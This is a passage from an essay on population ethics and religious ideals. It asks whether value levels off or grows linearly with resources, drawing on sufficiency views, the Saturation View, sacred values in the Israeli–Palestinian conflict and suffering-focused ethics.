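Absolute priority has the reverse problem. Raising one person from 5.99 to 6 would matter more than raising a billion people from 6 to 100. In a world with rare diseases and unpreventable accidents, a society would have to keep spending on harder and harder cases until nobody had anything above the minimum. The same would be true of a civilisation with 20 billion galaxies if more research always gave some chance of helping one more patient, so even a view with a low minimum could require all of its resources.

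Health policy raises a milder version of the problem. In *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, Campbell and Torpman (2023) introduce a paper by Campbell on disability-adjusted life years, each of which represents one lost year of full health. Preventing as many of these losses as possible per dollar can conflict with bringing everyone as close as possible to a sufficiently good life. Campbell takes this conflict as a reason to doubt sufficientarianism.

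Casal avoids the most extreme demands by requiring "adequate protection" against deprivation rather than that everyone reach the line, since some patients can't. Another reply is to make the priority a matter of degree. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the basic idea as giving "at least some priority" to people below the line. A large enough benefit above the line can then justify a small loss below it. This is more plausible, but meeting everyone's needs then no longer determines how to use the remaining resources.

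### Enough for later generations

Sufficiency has remained popular in debates about future generations partly because its rivals can be demanding. Casal observes that if there may be over a billion future people for each person now alive, adding up everyone's interests could require enormous sacrifices from us, whereas sufficiency requires only that we leave enough. The 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development had the similar aim of meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs.

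Casal calls one version of this idea Conservative Sufficiency. It lets people use natural resources as they like, provided everyone now and later has enough. One generation could therefore take everything later people don't strictly need. We also can't tell what the view requires until we know how many people there will be. An endlessly growing population would eventually run out of resources, while a shrinking one could survive widespread environmental destruction.

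She prefers Conservationist Sufficiency, the view that once everyone has enough, there is no longer a case for further environmental damage. She argues, for example, that Norwegians had no good reason to kill whales because they didn't need the meat, even if future people could also do without whales. The maximal form of her view would require conserving as much as possible once human needs are met, the minimal form would require only sufficient conservation, and the moderate form would require weighing any further damage against the benefits.

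These versions of sufficiency would lead to different bargains over space. A Conservative whose descendants were sure to have enough could let others take the remaining galaxies. A maximal Conservationist might object to each additional galaxy that anyone used. But Casal writes about the Earth, and her arguments about animals and biodiversity wouldn't apply to lifeless galaxies. Only the value of wilderness in itself might be a reason to leave those alone.

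## Bounded and pluralist views of the good

Someone who wants to preserve wilderness may also care about human happiness, knowledge and beauty. Pluralists think that several such goods matter in themselves, and many think that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, gives the example of a diner who has three potatoes for the main course and no grapes for dessert. The diner would swap one potato for five grapes, might want twenty grapes for the second, and might refuse to give up the last for any number of grapes.

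Carter thinks many environmentalists trade off human goods and ecosystems in the same way. Some losses to either would be too great for any gain to the other to make up for. The philosopher Robin Attfield objected that pluralism often makes the same action both right and wrong. Carter replies that this might happen to someone who follows several moral theories at once, but not to someone who weighs several values together. Once we know which combinations of goods are possible, and how much of one good we would give up for another, we can find the best combination.

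### Population size and average happiness

Carter's *Moral theory and global population* (1999) applies this approach to the question of how many people there should be. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, while the average view can favour one ecstatic person over billions of very happy ones. A pluralist can avoid both results by valuing population size and average happiness separately, with diminishing returns to each. A simple example is V = a/(a + 1) + n/(n + 1), where a is average wellbeing and n is the population in tens of billions.

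| World | Average wellbeing | Population | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 20 billion | 1.33 |
| Huge, with lives barely worth living | 0.01 | Unlimited | 1.01 |
| One ecstatic person | Unlimited | 1 | 1.00 |

Each term has a ceiling of 1, so no amount of one good can make up for a severe lack of the other. Carter concludes that weighing several values favours having far fewer people on Earth than there are now.

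Variable-value views multiply average wellbeing by a quantity that depends on the number of people. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. In the simplest version that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, V = a × g(n), where a is average wellbeing, n is now the number of people, and g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Suppose g(n) = n/(n + K). If K is 10 billion, a population of 100 billion has 91% of the maximum value possible at its average wellbeing. If K is 10⁵⁰, value is almost proportional to the number of people for any population that biological humans could reach.

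Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, argue that two leading views of this kind must be nearly linear. They start from a very weak requirement that adding certain good lives is an improvement, and plausible assumptions about how many people live across history and how well. The requirement matters because, under the formula above, adding someone half as well off as the average improves the outcome only if K is greater than the number of people who already exist. They conclude that the two views have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

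Their result still allows value to level off at a cosmic scale. If K is a trillion, the view is fairly close to total utilitarianism for the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far, but value levels off long before 10³⁶ people fill the Milky Way. But in a population that large, adding someone half as well off as the average would make things worse.

*What should we do about future generations?* (Ng 1989) also describes a theory that reduces the weight of large numbers. However, Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and kept the total view for impartial comparisons, while allowing that people may be partial when their own interests are at stake.

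### When numbers add nothing

Under average utilitarianism, population size has no value, so a second society as happy as the first would add nothing. Returns to resources then depend on how happy resources can make each person. If wellbeing levels off as resources grow, a small community with a few stars could get almost all the achievable value. But if one person's wellbeing could keep rising in proportion to resources, giving that person everything would raise the average in the same proportion, so returns would be linear.

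The existence of other beings also affects the curve. In the earlier choice between raising ten billion people from wellbeing 1 to 2 and adding new people at 1.5, the average view always favours the first option if nobody else exists. But a theorem from Tarsney and Thomas implies that adding 100 billion people is better if there are at least 4.3 billion other beings with an average wellbeing of zero. They note that trillions of vertebrates have been alive at any time in Earth's recent history. When the unaffected population is large enough, variable-value views also agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average wellbeing.

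Concern for equality can produce either linear or bounded returns. One egalitarian view in the same paper subtracts a penalty for inequality from total wellbeing. Copying a whole society doubles both the total and the penalty, so returns are linear. Another view ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies their wellbeing by β, β², β³ and so on, where β is slightly below 1. The value of adding equally happy people then has a ceiling. If β is one hundred-billionth below 1, about 69 billion people provide half the maximum value. But when many other people exist, this view gives the better off almost no weight compared with the worst off, which Tarsney and Thomas find very counterintuitive.

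### When goods multiply

A future that does badly on one good can still be excellent overall if we add goods together, but that one failure can ruin it if we multiply them. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give six scores between 0 and 1 (0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87), which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021. A world of happy, free clones might fail in this way for lack of diversity, as might a world of varied, happy drones for lack of freedom.

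Some failures could be hard to notice or avoid. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds may be much worse off than they could have been. If digital minds get the vote and soon outnumber everyone else, they could control society, which would be a disaster on views that prize distinctively human values. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

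They support the model by comparing it to individual lives. Someone may have good health, friends and enough money but be severely depressed, and the depression alone can bring their wellbeing close to that of an average person. The comparison makes it plausible that some goods depend on one another, but doesn't show that all do. The toy model also draws each score independently. If wealth and knowledge tend to improve many scores together, good futures are more common than the model implies.

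When a value system multiplies goods together, its returns to resources depend on how each good grows. If two goods each grow in proportion to the resources spent on them, the best split of R units is half each, and the product is R²/4, so returns are convex. If both goods level off, so does their product. If one factor is the number of lives and the others measure how good those lives are, returns are linear once quality is as high as possible.

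### One good without a limit

Adding goods together doesn't determine the shape of the returns either, because the good whose returns diminish most slowly eventually receives almost all the resources. Suppose someone wants a flourishing home civilisation and, much less strongly, as many happy people as possible. Let V = x/(x + 1) + y/1,000,000, where x and y are the numbers of stars used for the first and second aims. The first star used for the home civilisation adds half a unit of value, while each star used for the second aim adds a millionth. But the thousandth star would add no more to the first aim than to the second, so the best plan is to use 999 stars for the home civilisation and all the others for the second aim.

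With 10²² stars, the second aim contributes about 10¹⁶ units and the first less than 1. The view is therefore linear at this scale, although its holder would have seemed easy to satisfy when resources were scarce. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) similarly describes people's preferences as having a concave part for their own interests and a roughly linear part for moral goods.

This can happen even when no good is linear. If V = log(x) + √y, the best plan uses about one star in 50 billion for the logarithmic good. Multiplying the two goods in the first example, so that V = x/(x + 1) × y, would give the home civilisation about 10¹¹ stars instead of 999, still only a hundred-billionth of the total. Carter's refusal to trade away the last potato protects a minimum amount of each good, but it doesn't determine what happens to the surplus. A pluralist who adds up goods is satiable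 only if every good levels off early.

### The Saturation View

Variety might be a reason for value to level off. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most theories of population imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would improve that world and give it the same pattern of wellbeing as Homogeneity. If only that pattern matters, Homogeneity must be better.

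His alternative, which he developed while working with Christian Tarsney, takes experiences as the basic things that have value. It has four steps:

1. Place every possible type of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together.
2. For each experience that occurs, add intensity to its own location and to nearby ones, in proportion to how good it is. Count the intensity of bad experiences separately.
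3. In each region, convert intensity into value with a concave function φ that can never exceed a fixed cap.
4. Add up the results for good experiences over all regions, and subtract the results for bad ones.

MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Suppose experiences of a corner type have a total wellbeing of 8. Spreading this equally over that cell and its three neighbours gives each of the four an intensity of 2. Experiences of a type on the adjoining edge have a total wellbeing of 6, which adds 1 to each of six cells, including the first four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and are worth 0.75 each. The other two have an intensity of 1 and are worth 0.5 each, so the total is 4. If bad experiences of another corner type have a total wellbeing of −4, they subtract 0.5 from the value of each of four cells, which reduces the total to 2. Endless copies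 of one good experience cannot be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

The full view would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and each experience would affect only a tiny part of the landscape. MacAskill also suggests that φ should be almost straight until a region contains very many similar experiences. His example is φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which departs from a straight line by about one part in 10,000 halfway to the cap. For small or varied populations, value would therefore be close to total wellbeing.

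The point at which returns start to diminish depends on numbers that nobody knows. MacAskill uses illustrative figures of 10²⁴ regions and 10³⁶ similar experiences to get halfway to the cap in each. With these figures, getting halfway to the overall ceiling would take 10⁶⁰ experiences. If every affectable galaxy could hold 10³⁶ biological lives, each life would need 5 × 10¹³ experiences, or about 20,000 per second for 80 years, so returns would be linear across the whole affectable universe. If each galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ digital lives, 50,000 experiences per life would be enough, and returns could start to diminish. With far fewer regions or lower caps, a small part of the universe might be enough to get halfway to the ceiling.

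#### Objections to saturation

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why the value in a region should be capped. A logarithmic function has no ceiling but would also favour variety, because each further copy adds less value than the one before. This is a good objection, because the examples of monotonous worlds show only that returns diminish. MacAskill argues that there is "only so much evaluative terrain to be illuminated", but that limits the number of regions rather than the value of each one.

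MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can reach only a small part of the landscape, so a cap avoids the Repugnant Conclusion: no number of these experiences can match a varied world of excellent ones. If value grew logarithmically instead, enough of them could. For example, if nine regions each have an intensity of 10 and a value of log(1 + 10), a single region can match their total value with an intensity of about 2.4 billion. The cap also avoids fanaticism. The choice between a cap and a logarithm matters less for dividing a finite universe, since a logarithmic view can also get much of its achievable value from a small share of resources.

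Another reader pointed out that lives full of joy and pain can be highly varied yet barely worth living. Enough of these lives could still be better than a smaller population of wonderful ones. MacAskill accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion and doesn't find it repugnant. Readers also objected that someone's first taste of a new sweet could outweigh bliss for vast numbers of people if that kind of bliss is already common enough. MacAskill can reply that this happens only after an astronomical number of near-copies, but its rarity doesn't make it acceptable.

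A more basic objection is that variety may benefit nobody. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and no one better off, and the people living in Variety may never notice the difference. MacAskill compares this with a single, very long life, in which most of us would choose many wonderful experiences over the best one repeated forever, even if we could never get bored. But a person who makes that choice experiences the variety themselves.

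MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns suffering. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of a common kind of suffering to a terrible world makes that world hardly any worse, and one barely good new experience could justify it. If suffering doesn't saturate, the view gives overwhelming weight to preventing the worst outcomes and so becomes fanatical again.

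### A ceiling on the universe or on humanity's part

The Saturation View and variable-value views put a ceiling on the total value of everything that exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a ceiling hardly affects our choices. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, so it may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity could then affect only a tiny part of the total, and within that range value would increase almost linearly with resources.

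For example, let the value of the universe be W/(W + 1), where W is the total amount of good, and suppose humanity could add 1 unit by using everything within reach. If no other civilizations exist, using half of those resources adds 67% as much value as using all of them. If alien civilizations have already produced 1,000 units, using half adds 50.02% as much. Someone who holds this view and believes those civilizations exist will therefore bargain like a total utilitarian, even though the ceiling on value is the same in both cases.

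The Saturation View partly avoids this, since aliens affect the value of our experiences only if their experiences are similar to ours. An infinite universe would be a bigger problem, because every kind of experience might already exist infinitely many times. MacAskill's preferred response is to count further experiences as infinitely small improvements, which lets us rank our options but makes the differences between them very small.

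The alternative is to put a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If that ceiling is low enough, the view can be satiable. But it can also favour an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose aliens will produce either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability:

- Option A adds 1 unit in either case, so the universe ends up with 1 or 11.
- Option B adds 11.1 units if the aliens produce nothing and destroys 8.9 if they produce 10, so the universe ends up with 11.1 or 1.1.

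Option B gives the universe a slightly better result in both the good and the bad case. Someone who puts a low ceiling on the value of humanity's contribution can still prefer A, because the ceiling limits how much B's benefits count, so they don't make up for its harm. This preference violates stochastic dominance, which even many critics of expected value accept.

### Adding up goods and bads

A low ceiling on humanity's contribution leaves open how to count suffering and other bads. We can apply the ceiling to goods and bads separately and then combine the results, or subtract bads from goods first and apply the ceiling to what remains. Suppose one star's worth of good gets us halfway to the ceiling, so that g stars' worth gets us g/(g + 1) of the way, and one star's worth of bads is equally bad. The table also includes a version in which the damage from bads has no limit.

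| Future | Separate, with a limit on bads | Separate, with no limit on bads | Bads subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² stars, all good except one | 0.5 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| 10²² stars, 60% good and 40% bad | Almost 0 | −4 × 10²¹ | Almost 1 |
| 10²² stars, half good and half bad | 0 | −5 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| The same, plus one more good star | Almost 0 | −5 × 10²¹ | 0.5 |

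If we count goods and bads separately, one bad part in 10²² is enough to lose half the achievable value. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent. Raising the ceiling reduces the damage each bad does, but it also means that more good is needed to get near the ceiling. If value is g/(g + K), one good star gets 1/(1 + K) of the way to the ceiling, and one bad star subtracts the same amount if goods and bads count equally. So if one good star is enough to get close to the ceiling, one bad star is a catastrophe.

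Subtracting bads first avoids this but has its own odd result, shown in the last two rows. A universe with equal amounts of good and bad is no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia takes it halfway to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change in the balance could matter so much. It is also hard to accept, as in the third row, that a universe that is two-fifths hellish counts as nearly perfect.

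The worst futures pose a problem whether or not bads have a limit. If they do, making a terrible future vastly larger hardly makes it worse. If they don't, humanity's survival can seem not worth the risk. Forethought points out that if a single utopian star is close to the best possible outcome, filling every star with suffering would be over 10²² times as bad as the best outcome is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of that future were more than about one in 10²².

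### Are many views easy to satisfy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if few do. They conclude that few plausible views are easygoing. Linear views are fussy about both scale and efficiency. Views that cap the value of the whole universe, or set a very high cap on humanity's contribution, are nearly linear in practice. Views with a low cap that count goods and bads separately are fussy about bads. The remaining views set a low cap on humanity's contribution and subtract bads from goods before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these implausible for the reasons above.

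One reply is that a low ceiling fits the common intuition against giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that this intuition is unreliable, because people who get what they want soon want more, and might do the same in utopia. But wanting more doesn't show that what they have is worth only a tiny fraction of what they lack. Lay judgements also give the low ceiling some support.

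A defender can also question the objection to difference-making ceilings. Many people care about what their own family, country or species achieves, and don't think a distant civilisation's success makes those achievements less important. This is a natural way to think about a personal or collective ideal, but it is harder to defend as the impartial judgement Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for about which universe is better.

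The result about one bad part in 10²² may also be less absurd than it sounds. If each star supports a hundred billion people, one bad star could mean a hundred billion people in misery, about twelve times the world's present population. Someone might reasonably think that no number of happy people elsewhere makes up for this. We could also count a life as bad only if its pains outweigh its joys, so that toothaches in happy lives wouldn't spoil the future.

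People who are unsure which view is right may be easier to satisfy, depending on how they compare value across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally among one unbounded view and two views with a low ceiling. If extinction is set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, common-sense utopia scores almost 0 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others, for an average of 0.53. This scale assumes that equally much is at stake on every view. It would also have required people to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth when astronomers discovered how large the universe is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think better methods give unbounded views more influence, though they admit that plausible methods give different answers about which options are best.

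The most important reply for dividing resources is that a fussy view may gain little from having more of them. V(R) assumes the best available use of resources, so a view with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution can get almost all of its achievable value from a few stars, even if it counts bads separately. Its holder could let others have the remaining galaxies and lose almost nothing, provided that nobody used them to create suffering. If the other party wouldn't accept that condition, offering the holder more galaxies would not help.

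## Religious and traditional ideals

People who want to live as their great-grandparents did would gain little from more galaxies. Religious communities often want particular conditions, such as a day free from work or a burial ground near home, and most of these take few resources. But many of the same traditions have missions that extend to everyone alive, or to every being in the universe. Returns to resources therefore vary among religions and can vary within a single religion.

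### Ideals that need little

Under some religious ideals, value levels off at a very low level of resources. In the Book of Exodus, the Israelites gather manna in the desert, and those who gather a lot have nothing left over, while those who gather little have enough. Benedict of Nursia, whose sixth-century rule many Christian monasteries still follow, thought two tunics and two cowls were enough for a monk, along with about a pound of bread a day. Traditional Buddhist rules let a monk keep a spare alms bowl for at most ten days.

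A monastery can refuse extra wealth, so in principle wealth can't make such an ideal harder to fulfil, but refusing it is difficult in practice. The Cistercian order began in 1098, when monks left an established monastery to follow Benedict's rule more strictly. Within two centuries the order was among the great landowners of Europe.

The Jewish Sabbath requires even fewer resources, since it mostly means stopping work for one day a week. Leviticus extends it to the land, which must rest every seventh year. Farmers who observe this need about 17% more land for the same average harvest, but nothing beyond that.

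Much greater wealth would not bring an Amish congregation closer to its ideal. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people who live mostly in the United States, judge a technology by its likely effect on their community. Many congregations let members ride in other people's cars but not own one, or share a telephone in an outdoor booth but not keep one in the kitchen. Members worship in one another's homes, so a congregation usually has only 20 to 40 households and divides when it outgrows those homes.

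Such communities also need protection from outside influence. Benedict wanted the water, mill and garden inside the monastery so that monks had no reason to wander. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, accepting that high school could undermine the Amish way of life. Forethought notes that, on conservative and religious views, technological progress could continue to erode traditional ways of living. These communities could value a reliable promise of non-interference more than another planet.

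Other people may be less willing to make that promise than to give land. Justice William Douglas partly dissented in the Amish case because he thought the court should also hear from the children, who might want to become pianists or astronauts. Someone who cares about every child's freedom to leave may refuse to guarantee full insulation, even if the community asks for little else. The community's children will also need farms of their own, so if families are large, it will need more land in each generation.

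Care for ancestors requires descendants, and the Confucian philosopher Mencius considered having none the worst way to fail one's parents. One surviving line of descent is enough to maintain the rites, so a single family can meet this threshold. Ancestral places are harder to provide because nothing can replace them. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes how the Lakota Sioux, though impoverished, angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills. The Sioux say their claims to the land are claims to their identity as a people. They want a very small part of the Earth, but no amount of land elsewhere would replace it.

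### Missions with no natural limit

In Genesis, God tells the first humans to "be fruitful and multiply, and fill the earth". Some Christians take this as a reason to have as many children as God sends. If they value every additional child equally, their returns are linear. According to the Mishnah, a couple fulfil the legal duty to multiply once they have two sons, in the view of the school of Shammai, or a son and a daughter, in the view of the school of Hillel. Later rabbis encouraged couples to continue beyond that. The instruction to fill the Earth also sets a limit on territory, unless readers extend it to other planets.

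The Great Commission is Jesus's instruction to his followers to "make disciples of all nations". Its returns depend on how Christians measure success. If 3 billion of 10 billion people were Christians, and settling a second planet added 10 billion people, 4 billion of them Christians, the number of Christians would more than double, but their share of the population would rise only from 30% to 35%.

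| Measure of success | Before | After | Change | Returns if everyone converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Christians | 3 billion | 7 billion | Better | Linear |
| Christian share of the population | 30% | 35% | Better | None beyond 100% |
| Number of people who are not Christians | 7 billion | 13 billion | Worse | None beyond zero |

Only someone who values each additional Christian has a reason to fill every galaxy with Christians. Someone who grieves for each person outside the faith might prefer not to settle even a second planet, because a larger population could include more such people. Many missionary organisations instead count peoples, since the Greek word for "nations" can mean ethnic groups. They list thousands of peoples, but their task is complete once every group has heard the gospel.

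A mission can also aim to eliminate rivals. In Deuteronomy, Moses tells the Israelites to destroy every shrine to other gods in the land they are about to enter. That demand is absolute, but it covers only one territory. The prophet Micah imagines other peoples walking "each in the name of its god" while Israel follows its own. Someone who wants no false worship anywhere has a threshold at 100%, so a single planet of unbelievers among 20 billion galaxies would mean failure. A missionary who wants as many converts as possible would be almost satisfied with converting 99% of people.

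In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to free all beings from suffering. The eighth-century monk Shantideva prayed to remain for as long as space and living beings endure. The vow has no limit in time or number, but it doesn't obviously favour creating more people. Buddhists traditionally hold that beings have been passing through rebirth without beginning, so settling a new planet would give existing beings human lives rather than add new beings to save. They value human birth as a rare chance of awakening. The need for resources therefore grows with the number of beings who still suffer, and lifeless galaxies matter only if they can help those beings. Even counting beings may be a mistake, since the Buddha teaches in the Diamond Sutra that when a bodhisattva has freed countless beings, no being has really been freed.

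The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) thought that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all the dead. This task involves a fixed number of people. Roughly 100 billion have lived so far, about as many as in common-sense utopia, so one star might provide enough energy for all of them. Each resurrection would add value until nobody was left to raise. Fedorov also wanted the resurrected to settle other worlds and bring the forces of nature under rational control, and that ambition could extend across the whole affectable universe.

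Someone can want very little for themselves and still have one of these missions. Boniface, who lived under Benedict's rule, spent decades in the eighth century converting people in what is now Germany. As with other views that add up several goods, almost all the resources eventually go to the aim without a ceiling.

### Infinite rewards

Some religious doctrines don't fit any curve. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that a finite stake is worth risking for a chance of infinite happiness. If heaven is infinitely better than any worldly good, then any chance of heaven above zero is worth more than a guaranteed worldly good, and a zero chance is worth less. No probability makes the two equally valuable, which violates continuity. If we still give heaven the value 1, common-sense utopia and a pleasant afternoon both get 0.

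Expected value cannot rank options that each offer some chance of an infinite reward, because a 1% chance and a 99% chance both have infinite expected value. A believer can instead rank options by the probability of salvation and use worldly goods to break ties. When many people are involved, the natural extension is to rank options by the expected number of people saved. Returns are then linear in that number, and resources matter almost entirely for their effect on it.

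More resources may do nothing to advance some religious ideals. In the Letter to the Ephesians, salvation is a gift of grace that no one can earn, so a Christian might conclude that even whole galaxies of resources could not bring about more of it. Thomas Aquinas also thought that a single soul enjoying God would be happy without any neighbour to love. On that view, more resources could not make the soul any better off.

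### Sacred places

The Temple Mount in Jerusalem covers about 15 hectares, roughly a billionth of the Earth's land. Jews revere it as the site of their two ancient temples. Muslims call it al-Haram al-Sharif, the Noble Sanctuary, and worship there at the al-Aqsa mosque. The Jewish Press calls places like this "thick sites" because different groups give them incompatible meanings and no group can accept a replacement.

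If each side wants exclusive control, value for both is a step function, with no value in any share of the site below 100%. The biblical story of Solomon's judgment has the same structure, since two women claim one baby and half a baby is worthless to his mother. In the negotiations of 2000, the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak was ready to give up 93% of the West Bank but not sovereignty over the Temple Mount, and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat was just as firm. Giving each side more resources elsewhere, even a thousand galaxies, would not resolve this conflict.

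However, control of the Temple Mount, worship there and its holiness are different goods. Shalom Hartman Institute's *Keeping God on the Temple Mount* distinguishes sovereignty, which imposes a secular legal system on a territory, from the site's holiness in Jewish tradition, which lasted even while the Temple lay in ruins. Governing the site can't take that holiness away. Some religious Jews believe Jewish law currently forbids them to enter the Mount, so Muslim prayer there doesn't displace their own. The hardest conflict is over building a third temple where a Muslim shrine now stands, because two buildings can't occupy the same ground.

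Sovereignty may be divisible too. Breger (2021) reports that Barak consulted the law professor Ruth Lapidoth in August 2000 about alternatives to indivisible sovereignty over territory. Countries along the Rhine and Danube already share authority over navigation. Times Higher Education's *Sermon from the Mount* describes a religious precedent in which Christian sects, after centuries of rivalry, accepted a fixed status quo at their holy places in the region. It adds that Israel accepted a religious status quo on the Mount in 1967. The Christian sects accepted their arrangement out of exhaustion, so it shows that rivals can share a sacred place, but not that they will be satisfied.

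Some scholars think people learn to see territory as indivisible. *Uncommon Ground* (2006) attributes this to how politicians justify their claims, since a justification that wins support at home can make the other side's claim look illegitimate. *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (Goddard 2010) argues that this happened in both Northern Ireland and Jerusalem, and that in Ulster it led to almost a century of conflict before a settlement became possible. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* (Sosis) adds that people think of sacred land differently from cemeteries and houses of worship, which have clear boundaries. This gives more hope for dividing the West Bank than for dividing the walled Temple Mount.

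### Money and symbolic concessions

*Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out trade-offs. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues tested whether people behave this way. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They classified 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students as "moral absolutists", people who rejected any trade-off over the issue in question, however great the benefit to their people.

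The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, absorbs no refugees, and accepts a Palestinian state.
- The same deal, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The same deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

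Non-absolutist settlers and students opposed the deal less when it came with money or another practical benefit, such as a life free from war. The same offers made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. When the other side made a symbolic concession instead, absolutists became less hostile. The odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters among settlers, and the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among students. The concession didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, which suggests that they valued the gesture itself.

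These results don't fit an ordinary value function, in which adding money to a deal could never make it worse. Offering money seems to change the deal's meaning from a painful sacrifice to a sale. In 2005, Atran asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Atran and Axelrod report that 100,000 dinars was less acceptable than 10,000, and a million was less acceptable still.

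The deals in these experiments were hypothetical, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. They reported that symbolic concessions reduced support for violence among settlers and refugees, but among students they reported only a drop in outrage.

Some of the same researchers later found a similar but weaker pattern in Iran. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some participants also read that Iran would receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused. Among the 14% who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Other participants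 hardly responded to either.

A second experiment, with 579 people, found no such backlash over nuclear weapons. But only 75 of them held weapons sacred, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. The samples came from the internet and were 83% male, so they are weak evidence of how common these attitudes are in Iran.

A more general objection is that sacred values are only "pseudo-sacred", because nobody can devote all their time and energy to one value. In some studies, American students gave up supposedly absolute values to save many lives. Atran (2025) replies in *What Sustains Wars* that fighters and suicide bombers actually die for such values, and that his team has also tested people with real money. In one task, participants refused payment for anonymously writing "I don't believe in God" on paper and then burning it. This shows that some people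 refuse to sell a sacred value for money, but someone who would die for a sacred value might still trade it for another one. Ginges and colleagues themselves say that sacred values need not be infinite.

Atran reports that people who felt socially excluded began to treat ordinary values as sacred, so pressure on a group could create new obstacles to a settlement. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, also describe sacred values as resistant to discounting over time. A promise that a holy place will change hands only after a century may therefore do little to soften the loss.

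Eswaran (2021) considers symbolic concessions a possible way out when two sides hold the same land sacred, because they could move the dispute from absolute duties to costs and benefits. He warns that this "would take some doing". Polls give the idea some support. *Peace prospects faltering, poll finds recognition could change minds* (The Times of Israel) reports that 43% of Israelis who initially opposed a peace treaty would reconsider if a Palestinian state recognised Israel as a Jewish nation-state and acknowledged Jewish ties to the land. Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017) also found that recognising national claims was among the most effective incentives on both sides.

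In the general population, money can work about as well as recognition. The *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, tested several additions to a two-state agreement in July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Among Jewish Israelis who opposed the agreement, 46% became more willing to support it if Palestine recognised Israel as the state of the Jewish people, and the same share if Jews who had left Arab countries received compensation. Among Palestinian opponents, 37% became more willing if Israel recognised Palestinians' historic links to the land, and 40% if refugees received homes, land and money. The poll didn't separate people with sacred values from the rest, and refugees may see compensation as justice rather than as a bribe, so these results don't contradict the experiments.

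The agreement would give the Mount to Palestine and the Western Wall to Israel. Only 13% of Jewish Israelis and 22% of Palestinians supported this division of the Old City when asked about it separately, but 25% and 34% supported the whole agreement. So at least 12% of each group would accept the division as part of a larger peace but didn't support it on its own.

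## Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Some secular people who hold them hope that humanity never settles other galaxies. The bodhisattva's vow to free all beings from suffering is a religious counterpart to these views. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, counts a moment as suffering only if it feels bad overall, so a touch of sorrow in an otherwise pleasant evening doesn't qualify.

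The priority can be stronger or weaker. Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, distinguishes:

- Pure negative utilitarianism: only suffering counts, and happiness adds nothing.
- Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism: happiness has value, but no amount of it can make up for suffering beyond some threshold, such as torture.
- Negative-leaning utilitarianism: enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more by some finite factor.

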